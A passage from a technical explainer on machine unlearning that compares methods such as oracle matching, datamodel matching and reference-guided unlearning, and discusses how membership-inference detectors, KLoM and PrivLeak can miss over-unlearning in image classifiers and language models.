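The failure occurred even though this experiment had estimates of the targets, which developers normally lack. The estimates came from models that had never trained on the strings. Knowing when to stop unlearning an example was not enough, because nothing kept it at its target afterwards. Random strings may be an extreme case, since they are so similar to one another. But the photographs in a real deletion request may be similar too, especially if one person took them all at the same stable.

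The final state also resembles the two halves above. By design, just over half of the strings had passed their average unseen value, which is about where a loss-threshold detector would do no better than guessing.

### Oracle matching

If an example can drift past its target, the training objective has to be able to pull it back. *Oracle matching*, proposed by Georgiev and colleagues, does this by replacing the push with a destination. Suppose for now that a developer can look up the outputs of a retrained model, the "oracle", but not its weights. The algorithm is then:

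1. Start from the original model.
2. In each epoch, take the whole forget set and a random sample of the retain set.
3. For each example $x$, calculate the squared difference between the current model's raw scores and the oracle's, $\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\text{oracle}}(x)\rVert^2$.
4. Change the weights to reduce that difference.

For the horse photograph with an original loss of 0.1 and a target value of 1.4, the logit has to fall from about 2.2 to −1.1. Under this objective, the push weakens as the logit approaches −1.1 and reaches zero there. If updates for other photographs lower the logit to −6, the push reverses and raises it again. Examples still move at different speeds, but the fast ones can stay at their targets until the slow ones reach theirs.

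The results are consistent with this account. When Georgiev and colleagues repeated the likelihood measurement from the SCRUB run, overshooting was rare and examples that had reached their targets generally stayed there, so the exact stopping time mattered much less. Oracle matching came close to a retrained model's outputs using less than 5% of the computation needed for full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do equally well on the forget set. The sample of retained pictures could be as small as about 4% of the training data.

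The comparison gave the older methods an advantage. For each forget set, the researchers tried several learning rates and numbers of epochs for these methods and reported the settings whose outputs were closest to those of retrained models. A developer without retrained models couldn't choose settings that way. Oracle matching used the same learning settings for every forget set.

A linear model shows more clearly why matching settles and ascent doesn't. Let $\theta_{\text{full}}$ be the original weights, $\theta_*$ the retrained weights, $X$ the matrix of all training inputs and $\eta$ the step size. After $t$ steps of oracle matching, the remaining error is

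$$\theta_t - \theta_* = (I - 2\eta X^\top X)^t\,(\theta_{\text{full}} - \theta_*).$$

If $\eta$ is small enough, each step multiplies the error in every relevant direction by a factor below 1, so the model converges to the retrained weights. In a simulation with 100 data points, 400 features and five points to forget, combined ascent and descent progressed rapidly at first and then diverged.

In this simple setting, a developer could limit the damage by monitoring the gradient on the retain set, which is zero at the retrained weights. Georgiev and colleagues see no obvious way to apply that rule to neural networks. If the original network already fits the retain set, its gradient on that set is close to zero before unlearning begins.

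In the same simulation, matching the oracle on retained points alone made almost no progress, because the original and retrained models differed almost entirely in directions that the retained points don't measure. The method needs the oracle's outputs on the forgotten examples, which nobody has.

### Datamodel matching

*Datamodel matching* fills that gap with predictions. A *datamodel* is a formula that takes the list of examples in a model's training set and predicts the trained model's output on one example of interest. The simplest kind adds up a weight for each training example. To estimate the weights, Georgiev and colleagues trained many models on random halves of the data, recorded each model's output on the example of interest, and fitted a linear regression that favours weights of zero.

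If $\beta_i(x)$ is the estimated effect of training example $i$ on the output for $x$, the predicted output of a retrained model is

$$h(x) = f_{\text{original}}(x) - \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{forget set}} \beta_i(x).$$

Suppose the contributor wants three photographs removed. The original model gives the first one a logit of 2.2. Training on that photograph added 2.5 to this logit, and training on each of the other two added 0.4 to it. The predicted target is 2.2 − 2.5 − 0.4 − 0.4, or −1.1, which corresponds to a loss of 1.4. (The actual method predicts a raw score for every class, not one logit.) The same formula gives targets for retained photographs, including ones whose loss should rise.

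The effects of one photograph on another matter a good deal. If the prediction used only the photograph's own weight, the logit would be −0.3 and the loss 0.85, so unlearning would stop too early. Georgiev and colleagues tested the shortcut of ignoring these effects on CIFAR-10. It worked for randomly chosen forget sets, whose members are mostly unrelated, but not for groups of similar pictures, such as dogs facing the same way. Rescaling the weights didn't fix this. Real deletion requests are more likely to resemble the groups of similar pictures.

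Once the predictions are ready, the developer runs oracle matching with $h(x)$ in place of the oracle's outputs. On CIFAR-10 and on Living-17, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection, the results approached those of full retraining and beat those of every earlier gradient-based method tested. Some of those earlier methods did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. Oracle matching did worst on the retain set, where some outputs moved away from a retrained model's. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the updates were undoing some of the original overfitting.

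Those comparisons leave out the computation needed to build the datamodels. The main results used 20,000 models, each trained on half of the data. The researchers found that 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning, but training even that many takes roughly as much computation as 500 full training runs. A company would need to handle hundreds of separate deletion requests before this used less computation than retraining each time.

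TRAK, a faster method of estimating the weights, used a thousandth of the computation. Its predictions were worse, but the unlearned models still beat those from the earlier methods. Even the most efficient estimates require at least about as much computation as training the original model, so retraining remains the simpler choice for a single request. The experiments covered only one request at a time and classifiers with few classes. The weights might need recalibrating after many deletions.

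In datamodel matching, the training loss measures how close the model is to its targets, so deciding when to stop is fairly easy. But the targets are predictions, and if one is wrong, the model will settle at the wrong value with a training loss that is just as low. A detector is still useful for checking the result, preferably one that doesn't rely on the same datamodels.

### A completeness score for each example

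Wang and colleagues instead leave the unlearning method as it is and measure how far the model has forgotten each example. Their Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM) gives each example a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the model still responds to the example as the original model did, and 0 means that it responds as if it had never trained on it.

IAM needs the original model for one end of the scale and at least one reference model that never saw the example for the other. It converts each model's probability $p$ for the correct answer into a response, $r = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out high probabilities. (A slightly modified formula keeps $r$ from becoming infinite.) It then fills in $m$ evenly spaced levels between the two ends, 100 in the experiments, and fits a probability curve to the responses at each level. If $q_i$ is the probability that the unlearned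 model's response is higher than a random draw from level $i$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i\,q_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i}.$$

The weights $i$ give less influence to levels near the unseen end, where an example can easily exceed a random draw by luck. If the curves are very narrow, an example that is still a fraction $f$ of the way up from the unseen end gets a score of about $f^2$. For the horse photograph, that gives:

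| Loss after unlearning | Distance above the unseen end, $f$ | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (original model) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1.4 (target value) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Below 0 | 0 |

The image experiments used a score above 0.1 as the sign of under-unlearning. In this idealised case, a photograph could pass with a loss of 0.61, less than half its target. The last row shows that the score can't distinguish a photograph at its target from one far past it, which is a bigger problem for a stopping rule. Wang and colleagues didn't design the score to catch overshooting on forgotten examples.

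IAM did better than LiRA and RMIA at the task it was built for. With one reference model each, IAM had an AUC of 0.91 at separating retained CIFAR-100 pictures from 500 that a retrained model had not been trained on, while LiRA had 0.88 and RMIA had 0.87. The reference model doesn't have to match the original closely. IAM still performed well when the reference was a different and much less accurate type of network, and its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell by only about two points when the reference had been trained on CINIC-10. A developer might therefore be able to reuse an existing model, as long as it was never trained on the forget set.

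Testing whether IAM measures partial forgetting is harder because nobody knows the true degree of forgetting. Wang and colleagues trained models on data they had not seen before and saved 20 checkpoints during training. They gave every example at checkpoint $i$ a true score of $i/20$. The rank correlation between these values and IAM's scores was 0.71 on CIFAR-100, 0.65 on CINIC-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-10, higher than for the other measures they tried. But this test assumes the model learns every example at the same rate, which is doubtful for the same reasons that it forgets examples at different rates. The test also treats unlearning as learning in reverse, so it doesn't include examples that overshoot.

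The right score isn't always zero, either. After Wang and colleagues retrained a version of the language model Llama 2 without some news articles, IAM gave those articles an average score of 0.33. A developer who kept unlearning until the score reached 0.1 would probably have gone too far. During unlearning, IAM is most useful for finding examples that lag behind the rest, and developers need a second test to find those that have been unlearned too far.

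### Held-out pictures as the target

Reference-guided unlearning, or ReGUn, is the method by Mirlach and colleagues that trains a model to treat forgotten pictures like held-out ones. It requires far less computation than datamodel matching, but its targets are much cruder. Each step works like this:

1. Draw a batch of forgotten pictures and a batch of held-out pictures with the same number from each class.
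2. Run the held-out pictures through a frozen copy of the original model and average the predicted probabilities. Call the result $q$.
3. Change the current model so that its prediction for every forgotten picture in the batch moves closer to $q$, while ordinary training continues on a batch of retained pictures.

The frozen model did train on the forget set, but step 2 only runs it on pictures it has never seen. Replacing it with a retrained model in that step changed little when the forget set was random, because averaging over a batch removed most of the differences between the two models. The retrained model worked better when the forget set was an entire class.

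Like oracle matching, this objective can bring a picture's loss back down if it rises too far, but it gives every picture in the batch the same target. For example, the clear horse photograph should reach a loss of 0.2, and the one that shows only the ears should reach 3.0. If the held-out batch contains a similar pair of photographs, the average probability for "horse" is about 43%, so the method pushes both forgotten photographs towards a loss of 0.83, which is too high for the clear one and too low for the other.

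In a batch of mixed classes, the target is even further from what a retrained model would predict. A random batch of 128 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet covers around 95 of the 200 classes, so $q$ gives most of those classes a probability of only about 1%. If a model matched it exactly, its predictions would give almost no information about what any forgotten picture showed. Training on retained pictures and fixing the number of epochs prevent this. Mirlach and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and the balance between the two objectives, so deciding when to stop has become a matter of choosing these settings.

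ReGUn still gave good results on average. The table compares it with retraining on a vision transformer for three sizes of random forget set. The last column gives the AUC of a simple loss-based attack.

| Share of data forgotten | Model | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on test set | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Retrained | 61.5% | 60.9% | 0.505 |
| 1% | ReGUn | 52.9% | 52.3% | 0.405 |
| 10% | Retrained | 59.5% | 59.3% | 0.504 |
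| 10% | ReGUn | 63.3% | 52.7% | 0.455 |
| 50% | Retrained | 48.3% | 48.0% | 0.502 |
| 50% | ReGUn | 48.2% | 45.6% | 0.482 |

At 50%, ReGUn was close to the retrained model. Averaged over several measures, it was the closest of the approximate methods at both 10% and 50%. At 1%, which is nearer to a typical deletion request, it seems to have overshot, since reversing the attack's ranking gives an AUC of 0.595. A rule comparing error rates would have missed this, because the model was almost equally accurate on forgotten and unseen pictures.

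In the 10% case, the model got more of the forgotten pictures right than the unseen ones (63% against 53%), yet it tended to give the forgotten ones higher losses. A shared, spread-out target would produce this combination, because the model would still recognise many of the forgotten pictures but be less sure of them than it should be. A retrained model would be confident about some and plainly wrong about others.

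The extra computation is small because each step adds only one pass of the held-out batch through the frozen model, and a developer can save those predictions in advance. The main requirement is held-out data. The experiments set aside about 9% of the original training pictures, or 4,500 for CIFAR-10 and 9,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, but the number hardly mattered on CIFAR-10, and about a hundredth of the held-out set gave most of the benefit on Tiny-ImageNet. The held-out pictures must resemble the forget set. A later test with a detector needs different pictures, because the held-out ones have already served as the training target.

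## Over-unlearning and why a detector can miss it

Oracle matching and reference-guided unlearning can lower a forgotten photograph's loss again if it rises too far. Most other methods only raise the loss, so the developer needs the detector to show when a run has passed its target. The detector will miss this if it treats every high loss as a success, or if its accuracy has fallen to chance because the model no longer works.

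### Losses that are too high to be normal

A *one-sided detector* counts only low losses as evidence of membership. Suppose that losses on unseen photographs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and that losses on the forget set have the same standard deviation. The table shows the detector's AUC at three points in a run, along with the accuracy of a fixed cutoff of 1.1, halfway between the two groups' mean losses before unlearning.

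| Average loss on the forget set | AUC | AUC with the ranking reversed | Accuracy with a cutoff of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (before unlearning) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 82% |
| 2 (at the target) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 (past the target) | 0.08 | 0.92 | 41% |

The last model passes a rule that accepts any AUC of 0.5 or below. But anyone who treats a high loss as the sign of a forgotten photograph can separate the two groups slightly better than the detector could before unlearning began.

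The fixed cutoff makes the overshoot look minor. Once nearly every forgotten photograph has a loss above 1.1, the detector gets those photographs wrong but still gets 82% of the held-out ones right. Its accuracy therefore can't fall below 41%, however high the average forget loss rises. With 25 photographs in each group, the standard error is about 7 points, so a developer could easily mistake 41% for random guessing, whereas an AUC of 0.08 is much harder to overlook.

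Some evaluations build the same bias into their score. Hayes and colleagues describe one that scores unlearning by the number of forgotten examples an attack classes as unseen. In the example above, the attack would class 18% of them as unseen before unlearning, 82% at the target and 99.8% past it. The right value is 82%, because the attack classes 82% of genuinely unseen photographs as unseen, but a developer who wanted the highest score would continue unlearning past that point.

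The results of Mirlach and colleagues include a real example of over-unlearning. They made a vision transformer forget 1% of its Tiny-ImageNet training data using Bad Teacher, a method that trains the model to imitate a deliberately incompetent teacher on the forget set. The unlearned model's accuracy was 63.7% on the forget set and 60.6% on the test set, close to the retrained model's 61.5% and 60.9%. But the AUC of RMIA, the attack that adjusts for each picture's difficulty, was only 0.25, so reversing its ranking gives 0.75. The simple loss-based attack gave almost the same result. The model probably still picked the right label for most forgotten pictures, but with abnormally low confidence.

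A rule that accepts any AUC up to 0.5 would pass this model. SCRUB+R's rewind would probably pass it too, because it compares only error rates. The absolute value in the stopping rule guards against this, as does a detector that learns from labelled examples which direction indicates forgetting. (PrivLeak, a score for language models, records the direction in its sign.)

### How often to check

The PaLM 2 experiment by Hayes and colleagues shows how quickly an unlearning run can overshoot its target. The random strings were hardest for the membership inference attack to detect after two epochs, but by the tenth they were as easy to detect as before unlearning. Meanwhile, the attack was still right nearly 80% of the time on the personal information.

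The losses explain the difference. At first, the random strings had much lower losses in the models that had trained on them than in models that had never seen them. The two groups of losses overlapped heavily after the second epoch, then separated again, with the forgotten strings now having the higher losses. The losses on the personal information moved much more slowly towards the values in models that had never seen it.

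U-LiRA could detect the overshoot because its likelihood ratio works whichever group has the higher losses. A one-sided detector would have indicated success from epoch two onward.

How often a developer needs to check depends on how fast the losses rise and how widely they spread. If the losses follow bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, the AUC is within 0.05 of chance only while the average forget loss is within about $0.18\sigma$ of its target. That makes a window $0.36\sigma$ wide. If the loss rises by $r$ per epoch, the developer can be sure of landing in the window only with at least

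$$\frac{r}{0.36\,\sigma}$$

checks per epoch. In the example above, a steady rise from 0.2 to 4 over ten epochs means 0.38 per epoch, so a little over one check per epoch is enough. A per-example detector is less forgiving. Its $\sigma$ is the variation in one photograph's loss between models, which is usually smaller than the variation between photographs. If that were 0.25, the developer would need more than four checks per epoch.

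Real runs are rarely so steady, and gradient ascent tends to speed up as the loss rises, so it makes more sense to space checks by the change in loss than by epochs. The usual search over settings is also coarse. In their image experiments, Hayes and colleagues chose from runs of 1, 2, 5 and 10 epochs, and a good stopping point could easily fall between two of these.

A developer can check the AUC occasionally while it is far from 0.5 and more often as it gets closer. If it falls from 0.65 to 0.35 between two checkpoints, the run has passed its target, and the developer can return to the earlier checkpoint and continue with smaller steps. Some readings near 0.5 will occur by chance, so a smooth curve fitted to several readings is a better guide than the first reading close to 0.5.

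Lowering the learning rate helps only within limits. Georgiev and colleagues tried SCRUB at different learning rates to unlearn 100 related CIFAR-10 pictures. If the rate was too low, the model didn't forget the pictures, and if it was too high, its outputs on other data moved too far from a retrained model's. Even by a lenient standard, the highest usable rate was less than ten times the lowest. Oracle matching worked over a much wider range of rates.

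### At chance because the model is broken

Detectors look for differences in how a model responds to forgotten and unseen examples, so they will find none in a model that returns the same output for every picture. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of an unlearning method that replaces the model with such a constant function.

Every model unlearned with this method gives the same output, which is always at the peak of the "unlearned" curve, one of the two curves U-LiRA compares. U-LiRA therefore labels every picture "forgotten", which is right for all the forgotten pictures but wrong for all the unseen ones, so its accuracy is 50%. If both curves come from models unlearned with this method, they coincide, and U-LiRA does no better than chance. A classifier that answers at random also passes the test, for much the same reason.

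The detector is correct in a narrow sense, because no one can tell from a constant output which pictures the model trained on. But the formal definition of unlearning requires the model to resemble a retrained one, and a constant function doesn't.

Less extreme versions occur in practice. Georgiev and colleagues ran gradient ascent on CIFAR-10 with too high a learning rate, which brought U-LiRA's accuracy close to 50% but lowered validation accuracy by about 20%. In 2026, Mirlach and colleagues reported a worse case with LUR, a method that tries to reduce conflicts between forgetting and retaining. The table gives averages over three runs in which the models had to forget 1% of their training data.

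| Dataset | Model | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | AUC, simple attack | AUC, RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 100% | 94.3% | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| CIFAR-10 | LUR | 74.1% | 72.2% | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Retrained | 100% | 60.9% | 0.505 | 0.498 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LUR | 43.4% | 38.2% | 0.517 | 0.520 |

Both attacks perform close to chance, so a developer who looked only at them would think either LUR model had unlearned well. But LUR lost 22 points of test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and almost 23 on Tiny-ImageNet, where retain accuracy also fell by more than half. These figures may understate how well LUR generally works, because Mirlach and colleagues had to adapt it for the transformer they used on Tiny-ImageNet, and when the CIFAR-10 model had to forget 10% of its data, its test accuracy was only about 3 points below the retrained model's. AMUN on Tiny-ImageNet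 is a milder case that would be easier to miss. RMIA had an AUC of 0.510, but test accuracy was 52.6%, about 8 points too low.

Measuring test and retain accuracy at every checkpoint catches this kind of failure and takes little compute. The original model is a good reference for test accuracy when the forget set is small. On Tiny-ImageNet, retraining without 1% of the data lowered test accuracy only from 61.2% to 60.9%. Retraining without half of the data lowered it to 48.0%, so with a large forget set, even perfect unlearning would lower test accuracy.

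Running the detector on the retain set, as suggested earlier, would also help reveal over-unlearning. On Tiny-ImageNet, guessing "member" whenever the model classifies a picture correctly distinguishes retained from test pictures about 70% of the time for the retrained model, but 53% for the LUR model. The LUR model had lost most of the accuracy gap between data it was trained on and data it wasn't.

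### Comparing outputs with a retrained model's

For a more direct test, Georgiev and colleagues propose KLoM, the *KL divergence of margins*. A margin measures how far the score for the correct label is ahead of the scores for the other labels. To calculate KLoM for one picture:

1. Train 100 models without the forget set.
2. Train another 100 on all the data, then run the unlearning method on each.
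3. Record the margin that each of the 200 models gives the picture.
4. Sort the margins into bins and compare the two histograms.

If $P_b$ is the share of retrained models in bin $b$ and $Q_b$ is the share of unlearned models, the score is

$$\text{KLoM}(x) = \sum_b P_b \log\frac{P_b}{Q_b}.$$

The score is zero when the histograms match. An empty bin gets a share of 0.00001, which keeps the score finite, at no more than about 12.

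Suppose 20% of the retrained models put the horse photograph in one bin, 60% in the next and 20% in a third. A constant function whose margin is outside all three bins scores 10.6. If its margin is in the middle bin, it still scores 3.7 because it doesn't reproduce the spread. U-LiRA's accuracy is 50% in both cases.

KLoM can also miss over-unlearning if its bins are too wide. Georgiev and colleagues limit margins to between −100 and 100 and use 20 bins, each 10 wide if they divide the range evenly. The horse photograph's margin would be about −1.1 at its target loss of 1.4 and −6 at a loss of 6. Both would fall in the same bin, so the score would miss the overshoot. Narrower bins would fix this but need more models to fill them.

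It also matters which pictures the developer scores. Georgiev and colleagues report the accuracy of each method with the settings that gave the best KLoM on the hardest forgotten pictures. For one forget set of 500 pictures, the gradient-ascent model chosen this way had an accuracy of 10.9%, about what guessing among ten classes would give, compared with 88.5% for the retrained model. Probably no setting of gradient ascent came close to the retrained outputs on that forget set, so the best score was still poor and went to a model that could no longer classify pictures. In their main comparisons, they avoid this by also calculating KLoM on retained and validation pictures.

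Like U-LiRA, KLoM requires too many models to be practical for a single deletion request. It also measures how an unlearning method behaves on average over many runs, while a company has to approve one particular model. KLoM is more useful for testing, on a small version of the task, whether a method and its settings tend to overshoot. The company can then monitor the real run by tracking accuracy on the test and retain sets.

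### Damage to similar examples

Overall accuracy can stay high while the model gets much worse on a small group of examples. Dolgova and Stich found in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) that the damage tends to concentrate on examples that resemble the forget set.

In the main experiment, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 had to forget half of its couch pictures and keep the rest. The results are averages over five runs. The last column gives the share of forgotten pictures that a membership-inference attack classified as unseen, which should be close to the retrained model's share.

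| Method | Accuracy, whole retain set | Accuracy, retained couches | Accuracy, unseen couches | Forgotten couches classed as unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 71.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% | 65.7% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% | 69.1% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 69.4% |

Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would change without the forgotten examples, has excellent results in the first and last columns but gets a quarter of the retained couches wrong. Gradient ascent loses 1.3 points on the whole retain set but 33 on the retained couches. Couches make up about half a percent of the retain set, so a 33-point fall on them lowers the overall figure by less than 0.2 points.

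Dolgova and Stich explain the pattern with a linear model that predicts a number from a list of features. Gradient ascent on one forgotten example $x_f$ moves the weights only in the direction of that example's features. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, the prediction for another example $x_q$ has changed by

$$\frac{\langle x_q, x_f\rangle}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\Big[\big(1 + 2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2\big)^T - 1\Big]\,e_f,$$

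where $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$ measures the overlap between the two examples and $e_f$ is the original model's error on the forgotten one.

Suppose $\lVert x_f\rVert$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.05. After ten steps, the prediction for an example with an overlap of 0.9 has moved by 1.4 times $e_f$, and the prediction for one with an overlap of 0.1 has moved by 0.16 times $e_f$. After twenty steps, the figures are 5.2 and 0.57. Doubling the number of steps therefore more than triples the shift. Measured in squared error, the damage to the similar example is 81 times the damage to the dissimilar one.

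Training on the retain set during unlearning reduces over-unlearning but does not fully prevent it. For a simple classifier that learns random labels for the forget set, Dolgova and Stich prove that such training can restore the right outputs on retained examples without restoring them on new examples that resemble the forgotten ones. A developer should therefore check both retained and unseen examples that resemble the forgotten ones.

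Another approach removes the conflict from each update. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the average loss gradients on the forget and retain sets, one ascent step of size $\eta$ changes the average retain loss by about $\eta\, g_r \cdot g_f$. *Gradient surgery* subtracts the part of $g_f$ that points along $g_r$, which makes this change roughly zero. In tests on image generators, *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) found that the standard version could still destroy retained knowledge unless the learning rate was tuned carefully, and that simply alternating ascent with descent on the retain set could also destroy it. Surgery also protects only the average retain loss, so a step can still raise the loss on couches while lowering it slightly on everything else.

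To find local damage, Dolgova and Stich extract each picture's features from just before the original model's final layer. They rank the pictures by how closely these features match the forget set's average, divide them into bins, and compare the unlearned model's accuracy and confidence with the retrained model's in each bin. The gaps were largest in the bins most similar to the forget set, for both retained and test pictures.

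Without a retrained model, a developer can compare the unlearned model's accuracy on the retained pictures in each bin with the original model's. The retrained model still got 99.7% of the retained couches right, so a large drop in accuracy on them is almost certainly damage. The unseen couches are harder to judge, because a model that trained on half as many couches should do somewhat worse on new ones.

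The local teacher in the table, Dolgova and Stich's own remedy, is a small network trained only on retained pictures that resemble the forget set. Its predictions become the targets for the forgotten pictures. The procedure took less than four minutes, against 26 for retraining. When the teacher was trained on randomly chosen retained pictures instead, the unlearned model got only 20% of the forgotten couches right, compared with 53% with the similar pictures and 47% for the retrained model. A poorly chosen target can therefore cause over-unlearning even when training reaches that target.

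### Retained examples that become easier to identify

Unlearning can also expose people whose data stays in the model. Hayes and colleagues used U-LiRA to estimate the probability that each retained CIFAR-10 picture was a member, before and after unlearning. After NegGrad+, the estimate had risen for nearly 70% of them, probably because the method trains further on the retain set and the model overfits it.

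The share of examples whose risk rises is a crude measure. A small random change to the model would raise the estimated risk for about half of the examples and lower it for the rest, so figures just over 50% are weak evidence of a real shift. Nearly 70% suggests there was one, but the size of the increase matters more to the people affected.

A developer can monitor this by running a detector on retained and held-out examples at every checkpoint and comparing the result with the original model's. A sharp fall suggests the model is breaking down, while a rise means the retained examples are becoming more exposed. Part of a rise may be unavoidable, since retraining made retained pictures easier to identify in the experiment by Fu and colleagues described earlier.

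Fu and colleagues also built a stronger attack, for someone who can query the model both before and after unlearning. It sorts examples into retained, forgotten and unseen, using differences or sums of the two models' predicted probabilities. With the horse photograph's figures, the idea looks like this:

| Photograph | Probability of "horse" before | Probability after | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
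| Retained | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Forgotten | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Unseen | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

The attacker trains a classifier on these features using stand-in models, without needing to know the real model's design or the unlearning method. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack put 95.6% of examples in the right group, compared with a third for random guessing. It also identified retained examples better than attacks that used only one of the two models.

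That result came from exact unlearning with shards, so stopping earlier or later could not have prevented the leak. The developer can measure this risk only by testing the two versions of the model together.

Fu and colleagues tried three defences: returning only the predicted label, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network), and differential privacy. All three weakened the attack, and dropout gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy. Hayes and colleagues suggest training on the retain set with differential privacy during unlearning, which would limit how much that training exposes the people whose data remains.

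## Stopping rules for language models

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. It gives one loss for each token, whereas an image classifier gives one for each picture. A stopping rule has to combine these token losses into a single number, and developers have tried several ways to do this.

### A threshold taken from unseen text

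An early rule comes from Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They used gradient ascent to make GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, forget 200-token passages that were fairly easy to extract, and counted a passage as forgotten when two measures had fallen far enough.

*Memorization accuracy* is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is correct. For a passage $x$ of $T$ tokens, it is

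$$\text{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\big\},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

*Extraction likelihood* measures how much of the passage the model reproduces when it writes freely. The model receives the beginning of the passage and continues it. The overlap is the share of $n$-token runs in this continuation that also occur in the real remainder. Averaging over all the possible places to cut the passage gives

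$$\text{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \text{overlap}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\, x_{\ge t}\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation and $x_{\ge t}$ is the real one. Jang and colleagues set $n$ to 10, so only fairly long copied runs count.

The thresholds are each model's average scores on the two measures over 10,000 passages that the models had never seen. For the largest model, they were 5.5% for extraction likelihood and 34.0% for memorization accuracy. Unlearning stops once both measures are at or below their thresholds. The table shows the results of forgetting 32 passages at once, averaged over five random selections.

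| Model size (parameters) | Epochs | Extraction likelihood | Memorization accuracy | Accuracy on nine tasks | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 17.2 | 30.9% → 1.0% | 77.4% → 27.4% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.8 | 67.6% → 1.9% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.8 | 70.4% → 1.6% | 93.4% → 31.0% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 |

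The largest model lost little ability after unlearning, but the smallest could barely hold a conversation. Memorization accuracy seems to have determined when the runs stopped, because it finished just below its threshold, whereas extraction likelihood had by then fallen to between a fifth and a third of its level on unseen text.

Jang and colleagues also tried stopping earlier, once the passages were harder to extract than from OPT, a similar family of models whose training data contained fewer duplicates. Unlearning then took 8.0 epochs for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and its dialogue score was 11.6, about the same as before unlearning. The whole loss in dialogue therefore came from the six further epochs under the stricter rule.

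The rule resembles a membership test because it compares forgotten text with unseen text. Memorization accuracy is close to the error rate that SCRUB+R compares, applied to tokens instead of pictures. But the rule is one-sided, so a passage the model now predicts abnormally badly still passes. Its thresholds also come from the original model and stay fixed, so damage during the run can't shift them. Jang and colleagues chose not to use membership inference because they wanted to measure the risk to specific passages, not a model's general privacy risk. Their objection is fair for an attack's average success rate, but a per-example detector does measure the risk to specific passages.

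The thresholds were probably too low for these passages. One passage was a list of a publisher's office addresses, which presumably appears at the back of many books, so a model retrained without one copy would still predict it much better than ordinary unseen text. OPT's memorization accuracy on the chosen passages was between 53% and 69%, well above the thresholds, although OPT may have seen some of the passages in training.

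In a separate test, the 1.3-billion-parameter model unlearned groups of eight passages, each group from a single source, for ten epochs. Extraction likelihood reached zero for six of the eight sources but was still 12.1% for legal opinions, twice the threshold. Smaller groups with separate stopping points seem to help. Forgetting 128 passages at once did substantial damage, whereas forgetting four groups of 32 in turn, each until it reached the threshold, did almost none, and the earlier groups stayed forgotten.

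### Min-K% Prob

Membership detectors for language models often use *Min-K% Prob*, which looks only at the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. If $S$ is the set of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

A higher score suggests that the model trained on the text. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few surprising tokens, whereas easy tokens are weak evidence of membership because almost any fluent text contains many of them.

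Suppose a ten-token sentence includes a surname and a house number. A model that has never seen the sentence gives each of these two tokens a probability of 1%, and a model trained on it gives each 30%. With K set to 20, the score rises by 3.4, from −4.6 to −1.2. The average log-probability of all ten tokens would rise by only 0.7 if the other eight stayed the same.

Min-K% Prob is still a population detector, so it can give an unusual text that the model has memorised a lower membership score than an ordinary text the model was not trained on.

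### PrivLeak and the direction of its sign

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built a benchmark that uses Min-K% Prob to grade unlearning. One task is to make a language model with seven billion parameters forget a set of BBC news articles, and another is to make one forget the Harry Potter books. The privacy score, *PrivLeak*, compares the detector's AUC on the unlearned model with its AUC on a retrained one:

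$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

Zero is ideal, and MUSE accepts values between -5% and 5%. Negative values mean under-unlearning and positive values mean over-unlearning. The signs are confusing at first because the paper calls the forgotten examples "members", which would normally make them the positive group and put the AUC close to 1 before unlearning. MUSE reports an AUC close to 0 for the original model, so its figures in effect treat the held-out examples as positive.

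Suppose the AUC in this direction is 0.47 for the retrained model, as it was for the news articles, and 0.60 for the unlearned one. PrivLeak is then (0.60 − 0.47)/0.47, or +28%, which means over-unlearning. With the forgotten examples as positive, the same two AUCs would be 0.53 and 0.40, and the score would be −25%. Both the sign and the size change, so scores from papers that use different directions aren't directly comparable.

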